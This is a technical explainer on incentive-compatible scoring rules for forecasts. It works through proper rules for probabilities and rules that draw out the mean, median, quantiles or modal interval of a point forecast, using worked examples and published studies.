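# Paying for Point Forecasts: Incentive-Compatible Scoring Rules and the Effect of a Floor at Zero

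## What makes a payment rule reward an honest forecast?

A payment rule for forecasts, which statisticians call a scoring rule, is a formula that sets a forecaster's pay from the forecast and the outcome. Researchers use these rules when they want a person's real estimate and doubt that merely asking will get it. Economists, for example, pay laboratory subjects to say how likely an opponent is to cooperate, or whether they think they finished in the top half on a quiz. Meteorologists developed the same kind of formula to grade weather forecasts, and Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, list public forecasting tournaments such as Good Judgment Open and Metaculus among the current users.

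A payment rule rewards an honest forecast when telling the truth pays most on average. Some natural formulas for rewarding accuracy instead pay most for a wild exaggeration. One common formula for single-number forecasts, which cuts the pay in proportion to the squared error, does reward honesty. But a bad enough miss makes the payment negative, and since researchers can rarely take money from their subjects, many pay zero instead. With this floor at zero, an honest forecast may no longer pay most on average.

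### Beliefs and averages

Suppose a researcher asks a mechanic how long a repair will take. The mechanic thinks there is a 40% chance that it takes one hour, a 30% chance of two hours, a 20% chance of three, and a 10% chance that a seized bolt makes it take ten. These probabilities make up the mechanic's *belief*, which nobody else can see. *ExpEcon Methods* (Healy, 2026), a set of lecture slides for experimental economists, defines belief in terms of choices. Someone believes that an event has a 40% chance if they are indifferent between a prize if the event happens and the same prize from a lottery that pays out 40% of the time.

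A belief is a list of probabilities, and there are several ways to summarize it as one number. The *mean* is the average outcome, with each outcome weighted by its probability: 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.6 hours. The *median* is two hours, because there is at least a 50% chance that the job takes two hours or less and at least a 50% chance that it takes two hours or more. The *mode* is the most likely outcome, one hour. The three differ because the belief is skewed, with a long tail on the slow side. If the bad case were four hours instead of ten, the mean would drop to 2.0 hours, but the median and the mode would not change.

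The same weighting works for money. If the researcher offers the mechanic $20 if the job runs past two hours, the mechanic's *expected payment* is 0.3 × $20 = $6, which is roughly the average payment per job if the offer were repeated many times. A *risk-neutral* person cares only about this average, so they value the offer the same as a certain $6.

### A rule that pays for exaggeration

A payment rule is easiest to test on a yes-or-no event, because the expert's belief is then a single probability. Suppose an expert believes a new drug has a 70% chance of approval this year. The researcher asks for a probability *p* and pays $*p* if the drug is approved and $(1 − *p*) if it is not. This linear rule seems fair because it pays the expert more for putting a higher probability on what actually happened.

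But for an expert who believes the event has a 70% chance, the expected payment is 0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*), or 0.3 + 0.4*p*, which rises with *p*. Reporting 70% earns 58 cents on average and reporting 100% earns 70 cents, so an expert who wants the money will report 100%. An expert who believes 55% will do the same, and anyone below 50% will report zero, so the researcher learns only which side of 50% each expert is on.

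Suppose the payment is instead 1 − (outcome − *p*)² dollars, where the outcome is 1 if approval comes and 0 if not. A report of 70% then pays 91 cents on approval and 51 cents otherwise. The expected payment is 0.7[1 − (1 − *p*)²] + 0.3[1 − *p*²], which simplifies to 0.79 − (*p* − 0.7)² and is highest when *p* is 70%.

| Expert's report (true belief 70%) | Average pay, linear rule | Average pay, quadratic rule |
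|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| 50% | $0.50 | $0.75 |
| 60% | $0.54 | $0.78 |
| 70% | $0.58 | $0.79 |
| 80% | $0.62 | $0.78 |
| 100% | $0.70 | $0.70 |

The two rules differ in what a forecaster gains or loses by reporting a slightly higher probability. Under the linear rule, one more percentage point always gains a cent if approval comes and loses a cent if it doesn't, so at any report *p*, someone who thinks approval is more likely than not expects to gain by going higher. Under the quadratic rule, the gain shrinks and the loss grows as the report rises. Going up a point from 70% gains about 0.6 cents on approval and loses about 1.4 cents otherwise, which cancel on average if the chance of approval is 70%. From 90%, it gains 0.2 cents and loses 1.8. Healy shows that under every rule that rewards honest forecasts of a yes-or-no event, the ratio of the loss to the gain from going higher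 must be *p*/(1 − *p*).

The quadratic rule gives the expert a weak incentive to be honest. In the table, an honest report pays the most, but shading it by ten points costs the expert only one cent out of 79.

An approach that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage treats each possible report as a bet that the expert can pick from a menu. If the menu has two bets, one paying $100 if the event happens and the other paying $100 if it doesn't, the expert's choice reveals whether their belief is above or below 50%. Adding a sure $75 separates beliefs below 25%, between 25% and 75%, and above 75%. With enough well-placed bets, each belief has a different best bet, so the choice reveals the belief. The linear rule also adds bets, but they don't separate beliefs any further. Its 70% report, for example, is a seven-to-three blend of the two extreme bets, so it can never be worth more than the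 better of them.

Professionals have also mistaken rules of the linear type for sound ones. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) examines the version for quantities such as temperature, where the forecaster states a whole probability curve and earns its height at the value that occurs. Forecasters maximize their expected score by putting too much probability on the likeliest values. The paper finds the same flaw in a score that three meteorologists proposed in 1999 for judging weather forecasts.

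### Proper, strictly proper, incentive compatible

S(*p*, *q*) is the average payment to a forecaster who reports *p* and believes *q*. A payment rule is *proper* if S(*q*, *q*) ≥ S(*p*, *q*) for every *p* and *q*, so that no report earns more on average than the true belief. It is *strictly proper* if every report other than *q* earns less on average. The quadratic rule is strictly proper, while the linear rule is *improper*.

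A rule can be proper without being strictly proper. Suppose a rule pays $1 if the outcome the expert called more likely happens, and nothing otherwise. The expert with the 70% belief earns 70 cents on average from any report above 50%. No report earns more than the honest one, but many others earn the same, so the researcher can't tell whether a report is honest. A flat fee is also proper but not strictly proper, because it pays the same for every report.

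Economists call an arrangement *incentive compatible* when a self-interested person does best by answering honestly. Wang and Yu (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*, show that the same mathematics governs proper scoring rules and incentive-compatible mechanisms such as auctions. Propriety and incentive compatibility still differ, because propriety is a property of the formula alone and can be checked with algebra, while incentive compatibility also depends on the person being paid.

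A scoring rule is proper only relative to a stated class of beliefs. The linear rule works for forecasters who are always certain, since their best report is the 0% or 100% they believe, but it fails for forecasters with doubts. Weather forecasters often use the continuous ranked probability score, which compares a stated distribution with the observed value. Gneiting and Raftery note that it is proper for every distribution on the number line but strictly proper only for those with a finite mean. Waghmare and Ziegel therefore insist that anyone who calls a rule proper should state the class of beliefs for which it is proper. The class will also matter for the floor at zero, which can distort one forecaster's report but not another's.

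A proper rule stays proper if a researcher multiplies every payment by the same positive number or adds an amount that depends only on the outcome. Other changes can make it improper. Meteorologists often convert scores into "skill scores", which measure the improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the largest improvement possible. According to Gneiting and Raftery, this conversion generally makes a proper score improper. The effect can be small, so a researcher who learns that a rule is improper still has to work out how much it rewards misreporting. For one skill score, the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

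### What the definitions take for granted

All of this assumes that the forecaster cares only about the average payment. Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, calls risk neutrality the implicit assumption behind proper scoring rules. Someone who dislikes gambles may misreport their forecast to get a steadier payment, even if the average is slightly lower.

The forecaster must also have no other stake in the answer. In the drug example, claiming 100% instead of 70% costs the expert nine cents on average, which is too little to deter someone who owns shares in the company or simply enjoys sounding confident. The researcher could multiply the payments by a thousand, and the lie would cost $90. But in the closing section of his 1971 paper on the subject, which Sono (2006) quotes at length in English in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, Savage grants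 that large swings in pay make an expert think harder and warns that they also make attitudes to risk matter more. He hoped that small or even symbolic payments, on top of an ordinary fee, would be enough.

Savage raised a further obstacle with the case of a geologist who advises on an oil well. If the company will drill regardless, it can pay the geologist by the accuracy of the forecast. If it drills only when the geologist is optimistic, a pessimistic forecast may leave no outcome to score it against. The same problem arises when surgeons do not attempt an operation or a college rejects a student.

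However, people are often honest without being paid for it. John McCarthy, who helped found the theory of scoring rules, acknowledged in a 1981 letter that society may work better than such models predict, because people want to do what others expect of them regardless of reward. A proper rule therefore doesn't have to be people's only reason to be honest, but it should at least avoid paying them to be dishonest.

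### Where the idea came from

The theory began with Brier (1950). *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, written at the U.S. Weather Bureau, warned that forecasters who know how they are graded may choose forecasts to suit the grading system, by "hedging" or "playing the system". Brier's remedy was to ask for probabilities and penalise the squared gap between each probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This score is a penalty, so lower is better; with the sign reversed it is the quadratic rule. In Brier's example, ten real forecasts of rain scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster with no skill who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Some of the Bureau's forecasters disliked the method at first, which Brier attributed partly to their disillusionment at finding how seldom they could forecast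 rain with any confidence.

McCarthy (1956) turned Brier's problem of grading forecasters into one of paying them. He imagined a client who pays a weatherman according to the probabilities the weatherman states and the weather that follows. Waghmare and Ziegel credit him with the first clear statement of what propriety means. McCarthy (1981) recalled in the letter that he had also asked how to get the weatherman to carry out costly experiments that the client would think worthwhile. The solution amounts to selling the weatherman the business, along with a fair side bet on the weather. McCarthy added that someone had since found an error in the case of two possible weathers, but that he had lost interest by then and never understood exactly what the problem was.

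McCarthy's paper also gave the first general answer to which rules are proper, for events with finitely many outcomes. The answer depends on the curve of an honest forecaster's average pay plotted against the forecaster's belief. For the quadratic rule and a yes-or-no event believed to have probability *q*, the curve is 1 − *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest in the middle and rises to a dollar at either end. A rule is proper exactly when this curve is convex, meaning that it never bends downward, and when the average pay for each fixed report, plotted against belief, is a straight line that touches the curve where belief equals the report and lies on or below it everywhere else. Savage's 1971 paper developed this into a theory of eliciting personal probabilities. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (Hendrickson and Buehler, 1971) extended McCarthy's result to forecasts of continuous quantities.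 Gneiting and Raftery, whose report became a standard journal article in 2007, proved it for practically any kind of outcome, provided that the forecaster states a full probability distribution.

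## Which number is a point forecaster being asked for?

Most people who want a forecast ask for a single number, a *point forecast*, rather than a list of probabilities. The mechanic from the earlier example could honestly give several answers. The most likely repair time is one hour, the median is two hours and the mean is 2.6. A customer who asks for the "best estimate" hasn't said what they will use it for. One hour will be exactly right most often, but 2.6 hours is the figure to use when planning a month of similar jobs. If the mechanic's belief were symmetric around a single peak, all three numbers would coincide and the vagueness wouldn't matter. Beliefs about repair times, prices and incomes are seldom symmetric, because these quantities can't fall below zero but can run very high.

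*Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (Taggart, 2021) describes how Australia's Bureau of Meteorology ran into this problem when it wanted to compare its meteorologists' forecasts with those of an automated system. It could use the Brier score for the chance of rain. But it had been asking its meteorologists for a single number for the daily maximum temperature without any policy on whether that number should be a mean, a median or something else, so it had no obvious way to grade those forecasts.

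### How the payment rule picks the number

A payment rule determines which number is being asked for, because a forecaster who wants the money will report whichever number earns the most on average. Suppose the customer pays the mechanic a fixed sum minus a penalty for inaccuracy. The table gives the report with the lowest average penalty under each of six formulas, all for the same belief held by the mechanic.

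| Penalty | Mechanic's best report | Feature of the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2.6 hours | Mean |
| Absolute error (the size of the miss) | 2 hours | Median |
| Absolute error ÷ outcome | 1 hour | Median, after weighting each outcome *y* by 1/*y* |
| Absolute error ÷ forecast | 3 hours | Median, after weighting each outcome by *y* |
| Squared error ÷ squared outcome | 1.26 hours | Mean, after weighting each outcome by 1/*y*² |
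| Flat fine for missing by more than an hour | 2 hours | Midpoint of the likeliest two-hour span |

The *absolute percentage error* divides the absolute error by the outcome to make long and short jobs comparable. A one-hour miss then counts as 100% on a one-hour job but 10% on a ten-hour job, so the mechanic can almost ignore the seized bolt. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) proves a general result about weighted penalties. If a researcher multiplies a penalty by a weight that depends on the outcome, the forecaster should still report the same feature, here the median, but of a new distribution. That distribution multiplies each outcome's probability by its weight and rescales the total to one. With weights of 1/*y*, the probability of a one-hour job rises from 40% to 64%, which makes one hour the median.

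### An informed forecaster who loses

Gneiting ran a simulation to show how badly a good forecaster can score when the scoring rule doesn't match the question. The forecasters predict the value of a volatile asset one day ahead, on 100,000 successive days. Each value is the square of a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero. The distribution's variance on each day equals 0.05, plus 0.75 times the previous day's variance, plus 0.20 times the previous day's asset value. Most asset values are small, with occasional spikes. The correct mean forecast for each day is that day's variance, which averages 1 in the long run.

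The statistician knows this process and reports the correct mean every day. The optimist always reports 5 and the pessimist always reports 0.05. The table shows their average errors, so lower is better. A payment rule would subtract these errors from a fixed sum.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute error ÷ outcome | Absolute error ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
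| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| "Mr. Bayes" | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Of the first three forecasters, the statistician wins only on squared error. The pessimist, who knows nothing about the day's conditions, wins narrowly on absolute error and by a wide margin on percentage error. The optimist wins on what Gneiting calls relative error, which divides the error by the forecast.

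The statistician reports means, but the mean is the best forecast under only one of these four measures, squared error. Under absolute error the best forecast is the median, and the square of a bell-curve draw is so skewed that its median is only 0.455 times its mean, so the statistician's forecasts are more than twice as high as they should be. Mr. Bayes knows what the statistician knows, and also which measure will apply. He reports the day's variance under squared error, 0.455 times that variance under absolute error, and 2.366 times it under relative error, and no other forecaster does better on any of the measures.

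Mr. Bayes's best report under percentage error is useless as a forecast. On some days the asset is worth almost nothing, so any ordinary forecast is wrong by an enormous percentage. He therefore reports 0.0000000001 every day, which is always about 100% wrong, because no other report has a lower average percentage error. Even so, percentage error was the most common measure in three surveys of businesses that Gneiting cites, from 1995, 2006 and 2007. Between 44% and 52% of respondents used it, while 10% or fewer used squared error.

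### Announce the rule, or name the feature

Gneiting proposes two remedies. Whoever wants the forecast can announce the scoring function beforehand, so that every forecaster can choose the best report under it, as Mr. Bayes did. Or they can name the feature they want, such as the mean, and grade the answers with a rule under which that feature is the best report. The meteorologists Murphy and Daan introduced the word *consistent* for such a rule in 1985.

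Let S(*x*, *y*) be the payment for reporting *x* when the outcome is *y*, and let *t* be the value of the feature under the forecaster's belief. The rule S is *consistent* for the feature, relative to a class of beliefs, if reporting *t* earns at least as much on average as any other report under every belief in the class. It is *strictly consistent* if every other report earns less on average. A feature is *elicitable* if it has a strictly consistent rule.

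Strict consistency, like propriety for probability forecasts, depends on the class of beliefs considered. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean among beliefs with a finite variance. If the variance is infinite, every report has an infinite average penalty, so the mean does no better than any other number.

The Bureau of Meteorology solved its problem by choosing a scoring function to match what the public seemed to mind. A team there judged that people would rather get five forecasts that each miss by 1°C than four perfect ones and a 4°C miss. It also judged that a 9°C miss and a perfect forecast were better than an 8°C miss and a 4°C miss, because one terrible forecast damages the Bureau's reputation about as much as another. Average absolute error gets the first comparison wrong, and average squared error gets the second wrong. The team adopted Huber loss, which grows with the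 square of the error up to a limit, here 3°C, and in a straight line beyond it. The best report under this loss is the "Huber mean", a compromise between the median and the mean that does not depend on how extreme the tails of the forecaster's belief are.

When forecasts are graded on several measures, no single set of numbers may be best for all of them. The U.S. Census Bureau planned to grade its population estimates against the 2010 census on five measures, including squared error and percentage error. Gneiting points out that no set of estimates can aim for the best result on both, because the best estimate under each is a different feature of the forecaster's probability distribution. For forecasting competitions that use several such measures, Gneiting recommends letting entrants submit a separate number for each.

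Announcing a formula also leaves the arithmetic to the forecaster, and few mechanics would work out a reweighted median in their heads, so it is easier for them if the request names the feature. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) note in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* that if the rule is consistent for the named feature, a forecaster who wants the best average score need only report that feature.

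### Why absolute error draws out the median

Let *m* be a median of the forecaster's belief and *x* a higher report. If the outcome is *m* or less, reporting *x* instead of *m* adds *x* − *m* to the error. If the outcome is above *m*, reporting *x* can reduce the error by at most *x* − *m*. The outcome is *m* or less with probability at least one half, so the increase is at least as likely as the reduction and at least as large. On average, then, *x* cannot do better than *m*, and it ties only if it is also a median, which can happen when the belief has a gap in the middle. The same argument in reverse covers reports below *m*. Absolute error is therefore strictly consistent for the median, provided that the belief has a finite mean.

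Raising the mechanic's forecast from two hours to three adds an hour to the error if the job takes one or two hours, which has a 70% chance, and removes an hour otherwise. The average error therefore rises from 1.4 hours to 1.8.

Charging different rates for overestimates and underestimates moves the best report away from the median. The *α-quantile* of a belief is the value that the outcome has probability α of being at or below, so the median is the 0.5-quantile. Suppose the penalty is 1 − α for each unit of overestimate and α for each unit of underestimate. Raising the report slightly from *x* increases the expected penalty, per unit, by 1 − α times the probability that the outcome is at or below *x*, and reduces it by α times the probability that the outcome is above *x*. The best report is where these are equal, which happens when the probability of being at or below *x* is α. If the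 garage charges the mechanic four times as much for an hour's underestimate as for an hour's overestimate, α is 0.8 and the best report is three hours.

Straight-line penalties are only one member of a larger family. Drawing on work by Thomson and by Saerens, Gneiting gives its general form. Under mild smoothness conditions, a penalty is consistent for the α-quantile if and only if it can be written as

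(**1**(*x* ≥ *y*) − α) × (*g*(*x*) − *g*(*y*)),

where **1**(*x* ≥ *y*) equals 1 if the forecast is at least as high as the outcome and 0 if not, and *g* is a function that never decreases. It is strictly consistent if *g* always increases and has a finite average under the belief. These are the *generalized piecewise linear* functions, and setting *g*(*t*) = *t* gives back the straight-line penalty. With *g*(*t*) = log *t* and α = 0.5, the penalty depends only on the ratio of forecast to outcome, so estimating one hour for a two-hour job costs the same as estimating ten hours for a twenty-hour job. The best report is still the median, because stretching the scale does not change which value is in the middle. The mean has no such protection. A penalty on the squared gap between the logarithms draws out the geometric mean, which for the mechanic is about 1.9 hours instead of 2.6.

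Ehm and colleagues show that every rule in this family amounts to a collection of bets, much like Savage's menu for probabilities. Each bet costs a fixed stake and pays a fixed prize if the outcome is above the bet's threshold. If the stake is $1 and the prize is $2, the bet is worth taking only when the forecaster's median is above the threshold. Reporting *x* means taking every bet with a threshold below *x* and declining the rest, and the function *g* sets the size of the bets in each range of thresholds. A forecaster who reports more than their median takes bets that lose money on average, and one who reports less turns down bets that would make money on average.

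### Why no rule draws out the mode

Some features have no strictly consistent rule. The simplest example is the variance, which measures how spread out a belief is. Suppose a rule gave forecasters their highest average pay only when they reported the variance. One mechanic is certain a job takes one hour, and another is certain it takes three. Both beliefs have a variance of zero, so both mechanics do best by reporting zero. A third mechanic thinks one hour and three hours are equally likely. For any report, this mechanic's average pay is halfway between what the other two would get for the same report, so zero must be the best report here too. But the third mechanic's variance is 1, so no such rule can exist. The same argument, which Gneiting credits to Osband, rules out any feature that can have the same value for two beliefs but a different value for a blend of them.

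A researcher who wants the variance can still get it by asking two questions. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, explain that the mean of the outcome and the mean of its square are both elicitable, and that subtracting the square of the first from the second gives the variance.

The mode passes Osband's test, because blending two beliefs with the same mode does not change the mode, but it is still not elicitable. Heinrich proved this in 2014 using beliefs that have a very tall, thin spike containing almost no probability. Few real beliefs look like that, so a rule might still have worked for more ordinary ones. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, proved that none does, even when every belief in the class is a continuous curve with a single peak.

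The proof uses beliefs that are almost flat. Suppose two mechanics both think that any repair time between one and three hours is nearly as likely as any other, but one belief has a slight peak at 1.5 hours and the other has one at 2.5. A rule for the mode must pay the first mechanic more on average for reporting 1.5, and the second more for reporting 2.5. As both peaks shrink to nothing, the two beliefs approach the same flat one, so under that flat belief the two reports must earn the same on average. This has to hold for every flat range that includes both 1.5 and 2.5, whether it ends at 3 hours, 3.1 or 4. Average pay can match over all of these ranges only if the two reports earn the same at practically every outcome outside the gap between them. A further step extends this to outcomes inside the gap. Pay then does not depend on the report, so the rule gives no incentive to report the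 mode.

The proof concerns quantities that can take any value on a continuous scale. If the outcome can take only separate values, such as whole hours, a prize for an exactly correct answer does reward forecasters for reporting the mode, but on a continuous scale nobody would ever win that prize. Dearborn and Frongillo also showed that no finite set of the usual questions, such as those about means and quantiles, gives enough information to calculate the mode.

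### What a cut-off payment draws out

The closest a researcher can get is a *cut-off payment*, a fixed sum if the forecast is within a stated distance of the outcome and nothing otherwise. The average payment is the fixed sum times the probability that the outcome falls within that distance of the report. The best report is therefore the midpoint of the *modal interval*, the most probable interval whose width is twice that distance. When only one interval is the most probable, its midpoint is elicitable, because the cut-off payment is strictly consistent for it.

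As the permitted distance shrinks, the midpoint approaches the mode, but with a tight distance the forecaster seldom wins. Canen and Chakraborty (2022), in *Choosing the Best Incentives for Belief Elicitation*, prove that if a belief has a single peak, the best report is never further from the mode than the permitted distance. With a generous distance, the best report can therefore be far from the mode. If the mechanic must name the exact hour, the best report is one hour. With an hour's leeway it is two, because that report wins if the job takes one, two or three hours, which has a 90% chance.

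A rule can also set the allowed error as a ratio. For patients' survival times, Henderson, Jones and Stare suggested in 2001 that a prediction of two months should count as accurate if death comes between one and four months. Gneiting shows that the best report is then the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, of the most probable interval whose upper end is four times its lower end. This can differ from the best report under a rule that allows an error of, for example, a month either way.

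Canen and Chakraborty argue that a mismatch between how guesses were paid for and how they were interpreted may have affected the conclusions of a well-known field experiment. Cantoni and colleagues (2019) studied a protest in Hong Kong. They paid participants HK$10 for guessing, to within two percentage points, what share of the others planned to attend, and later told them the real share. People who then raised their guess became less likely to protest. Cantoni and colleagues read the guesses as means and concluded that people tend to stay home when they expect others to turn out.

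But the payment was a cut-off payment with a narrow range, so it elicited something close to the mode. Canen and Chakraborty give the example of a belief with a mode of 14% and a mean of 27%. When a person with this belief learns that the real share is 17%, the mode rises and the mean falls, so the person reports a higher number but expects fewer protesters on average. If people decide based on the mean, staying at home fits the opposite theory, in which people protest when they expect others to. Fitting a range of beliefs to the experiment's data, Canen and Chakraborty estimate that for over a third of participants, the mean would have moved in the opposite direction to the report. They do not claim that the original conclusion is wrong. It holds if beliefs were symmetric with a single peak, but the point forecasts alone cannot establish that they were.

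### What people report when nobody specifies

Surveys often don't specify which feature of the distribution to report, and pay nothing for accuracy. Canen and Chakraborty note that even a perfectly rational respondent then has no reason to prefer one feature to another. Any pattern in the answers must come from habit or from how people understand the question.

One way to find the pattern is to ask for probabilities as well. The Survey of Professional Forecasters collects both point predictions and probabilities for U.S. growth and inflation, and *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters* (Engelberg, Manski and Williams, 2009) compares the two. Most point predictions were close to the middle of the forecaster's own distribution. The rest tended to give a more favorable view of the economy than the forecaster's mean, median or mode.

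In a laboratory, researchers can set participants' beliefs by showing them the distribution. Kröger and Pierrot did this in *What point of a distribution summarises point predictions?* and asked participants for their best guess of the next draw. Most answers were close to the mean, the median or the mode.

Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019), in *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, showed how to test whether point forecasts are means, medians or modes using only the forecasts and the outcomes. If the forecasts are rational means, the errors should average zero, and nothing the forecaster knew at the time should predict them. If they are rational medians, overestimates and underestimates should be equally common, again whatever the forecaster knew. The mode has no exact test of this kind, so they used a smoothed version of the modal-interval midpoint and let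 the interval narrow as the sample grew.

They applied the tests to 3,916 forecasts and outcomes from 2,628 people in a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey, which asks people what they think their annual earnings will be in four months. The tests rejected the mean and the median, but not the mode. When the tests checked whether the forecast itself predicted the errors, the p-values were 0.014 for the mean, below 0.001 for the median and 0.77 for the mode. People seem to have reported the income they thought most likely and left out the less likely events that would change it. However, the mode test needs more data to detect a given departure, which may partly explain why it didn't reject the mode here. It did reject the mode for some other forecasts in the same paper.

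The result also varied with age and income. For older people on low incomes, only the mode fitted. For people on high incomes, almost any feature did, possibly because their beliefs were closer to symmetric. For people under 40 on low incomes, no feature fitted, which suggests that they made systematic mistakes about their future pay.

Dimitriadis and colleagues got a different result when they tested 192 quarterly forecasts of U.S. growth that Federal Reserve staff made between 1967 and 2015 for the committee that sets interest rates. When compared with the first or second official estimate of growth, the forecasts were consistent with the mean, and the tests rejected the median and the mode. When compared with the latest revised figures, they were consistent with the median as well. According to Reifschneider and Tulip, whom the paper cites, the staff typically regard these forecasts as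 modes. But the staff rely on econometric models, which nearly always predict the mean. A researcher who pooled forecasts from households and professionals who weren't told which number to report could easily be averaging modes with means.

Even forecasters who are asked for the mean may not report it accurately. Dimitriadis and colleagues cite a 1964 experiment by Peterson and Miller in which subjects could predict the mode and the median accurately under suitable incentives but struggled to estimate the mean.

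### What "improper" means for a point forecast

Strictly, *proper* and *improper* describe rules for probability forecasts, while a rule for point forecasts is consistent or inconsistent for a particular feature of the distribution, such as the mean. Researchers who call a point-forecast rule "improper" usually mean that it is not consistent for the mean. Absolute error and the cut-off payment are both improper in this sense, though each is a sound way to pay for a number other than the mean.

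Gneiting shows that any rule that is consistent for some feature, such as the mean or median, can be turned into a proper rule for probability forecasts. The forecaster reports a full distribution, and the payer calculates the feature from it and pays as though the forecaster had reported that number. The new rule is proper because the forecaster's true belief always yields the number with the highest expected payment. It is generally not strictly proper, because any other distribution with the same value of the feature would earn just as much.

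Whether an "improper" rule encourages dishonesty depends on the question asked. A forecaster asked for their median and paid based on absolute error has an incentive to report it truthfully. If the forecaster is asked for their mean instead, the same payment rewards a false answer whenever the mean and median differ. If the question is only "what is your best estimate?", reporting the median is not a lie, but a researcher who treats the answer as a mean will draw the wrong conclusion.

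## Why does the quadratic rule draw out the mean?

The quadratic rule pays *B*(1 − (*x* − *y*)²/*c*²) for a report *x* and an outcome *y*. *B* is the maximum payment, earned when the report is exactly right, and *c* is the *cut-off distance*, the error at which the payment reaches zero. If *B* is $50 and *c* is four hours, a mechanic who misses by two hours earns $37.50 and one who misses by four earns nothing.

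A forecaster who wants the highest average pay under this rule needs the lowest average squared error. Let *m* be the mean of the forecaster's belief. The error has two parts, the distance from the report to the mean and the distance from the mean to the outcome, so *x* − *y* = (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − *y*). Squaring both sides gives

(*x* − *y*)² = (*x* − *m*)² + 2(*x* − *m*)(*m* − *y*) + (*m* − *y*)².

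Now average this over the possible outcomes. The term (*x* − *m*)² doesn't involve the outcome, so it stays as it is. The product term disappears, because outcomes above and below the mean cancel and *m* − *y* averages zero. The average of (*m* − *y*)² is the variance of the belief. The forecaster's average pay is therefore

B(1 − variance/*c*² − (*x* − *m*)²/*c*²).

The report affects only the last term, not the variance. That term is zero when *x* = *m* and reduces the expected pay at any other report. The researcher doesn't need to know the shape of the belief for this to work, as long as its variance is finite.

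The mechanic puts 40% on one hour, 30% on two, 20% on three and 10% on ten, which gives a mean of 2.6. If the mechanic raises the report slightly from 2.6, the squared error grows if the job takes one or two hours and shrinks if it takes three or ten, at a rate proportional to the outcome's distance from 2.6. Weighted by probability, the distances below the mean add up to 0.4 × 1.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.82. Those above it add up to 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 7.4, which is also 0.82, so the mechanic gains nothing by moving the report.

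### What a misreport costs

Suppose the garage instead asks how long a job will take as a multiple of the time in the manufacturer's manual, and sets B at $50 and *c* at 1. The mechanic thinks there is a 50% chance that the job takes exactly the manual's time, a 30% chance that it takes 1.2 times as long, and a 20% chance that it takes 1.7 times as long. The mean is 1.2 and the variance is 0.07, so the mechanic earns $50 × (1 − 0.07) = $46.50 on average by reporting honestly.

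| Report | Average pay | Cost of the misreport |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (honest) | $46.50 | nothing |
| 1.25 | $46.38 | $0.12 |
| 1.3 | $46.00 | $0.50 |
| 1.4 | $44.50 | $2.00 |
| 1.7 | $34.00 | $12.50 |

The cost of a misreport grows with the square of its size, so small misreports cost almost nothing. Rounding 1.2 up to 1.25, for example, costs about a quarter of one percent of the average pay. Reporting the most likely value, 1.0, costs only $2, so the rule gives a mechanic little incentive to work out the mean instead.

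The quadratic rule is equivalent to a shop that sells shares in the outcome. Each share pays $*y*, so a share in this job is worth $1.20 to the mechanic on average. The first share costs almost nothing, and the price rises by a cent with each one sold. Reporting *x* means buying shares until the price reaches $*x*. An honest mechanic buys 120 shares and stops when the next one would cost more than it is worth. A mechanic who reports 1.3 buys ten more at an average price of $1.25, losing an average of five cents on each, or 50 cents in total. Reporting 1.4 means buying another ten at an average loss of 15 cents each.

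### The tangent line

Many other rules also draw out the mean, and one picture covers them all. Draw a convex curve, which never bends downward, over an axis that shows the quantity in question. The forecaster's report *x* is a point on the axis. Draw the straight line that touches the curve above that point, and when the outcome *y* arrives, pay the forecaster the height of the line at *y*. In symbols,

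payment = *u*(*x*) + *u*′(*x*)(*y* − *x*) + *k*(*y*),

where *u* is the curve, *u*′(*x*) is its slope at *x*, and *k*(*y*) is any amount that depends only on the outcome.

Because each line is straight, its average height over the possible outcomes equals its height at the mean outcome, *m*, so the forecaster wants the line that is highest at *m*. Every tangent line lies on or below the curve, and the one drawn at *m* touches the curve there, so no other line can be higher at that point. If the curve bends upward everywhere, every other line is strictly lower at *m*, and the rule is strictly consistent for the mean. If *m* lies on a straight part of the curve, all the reports along that part share one line and pay the same, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer the true mean to other reports on that part.

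A misreport costs the gap, at *m*, between the curve and the line drawn at *x*. Gneiting calls penalties of this form *Bregman functions*.

The quadratic rule comes from the parabola *u*(*x*) = B*x*²/*c*², whose slope at *x* is 2B*x*/*c*². The tangent at *x* has a height of B(2*xy* − *x*²)/*c*² at the outcome *y*. Adding *k*(*y*) = B − B*y*²/*c*² gives the quadratic rule, B − B(*x* − *y*)²/*c*². At *m*, the gap between the parabola and the tangent is B(*x* − *m*)²/*c*², the same cost as before. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, break the rule down in the same way for quantities between 0 and 1.

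A yes-or-no event is a special case. If the outcome is coded as 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, its mean is the event's probability. The heights of the line drawn at *p* are then the payments for the two outcomes, one at 1 and the other at 0, and the curve is McCarthy's convex curve for probability forecasts.

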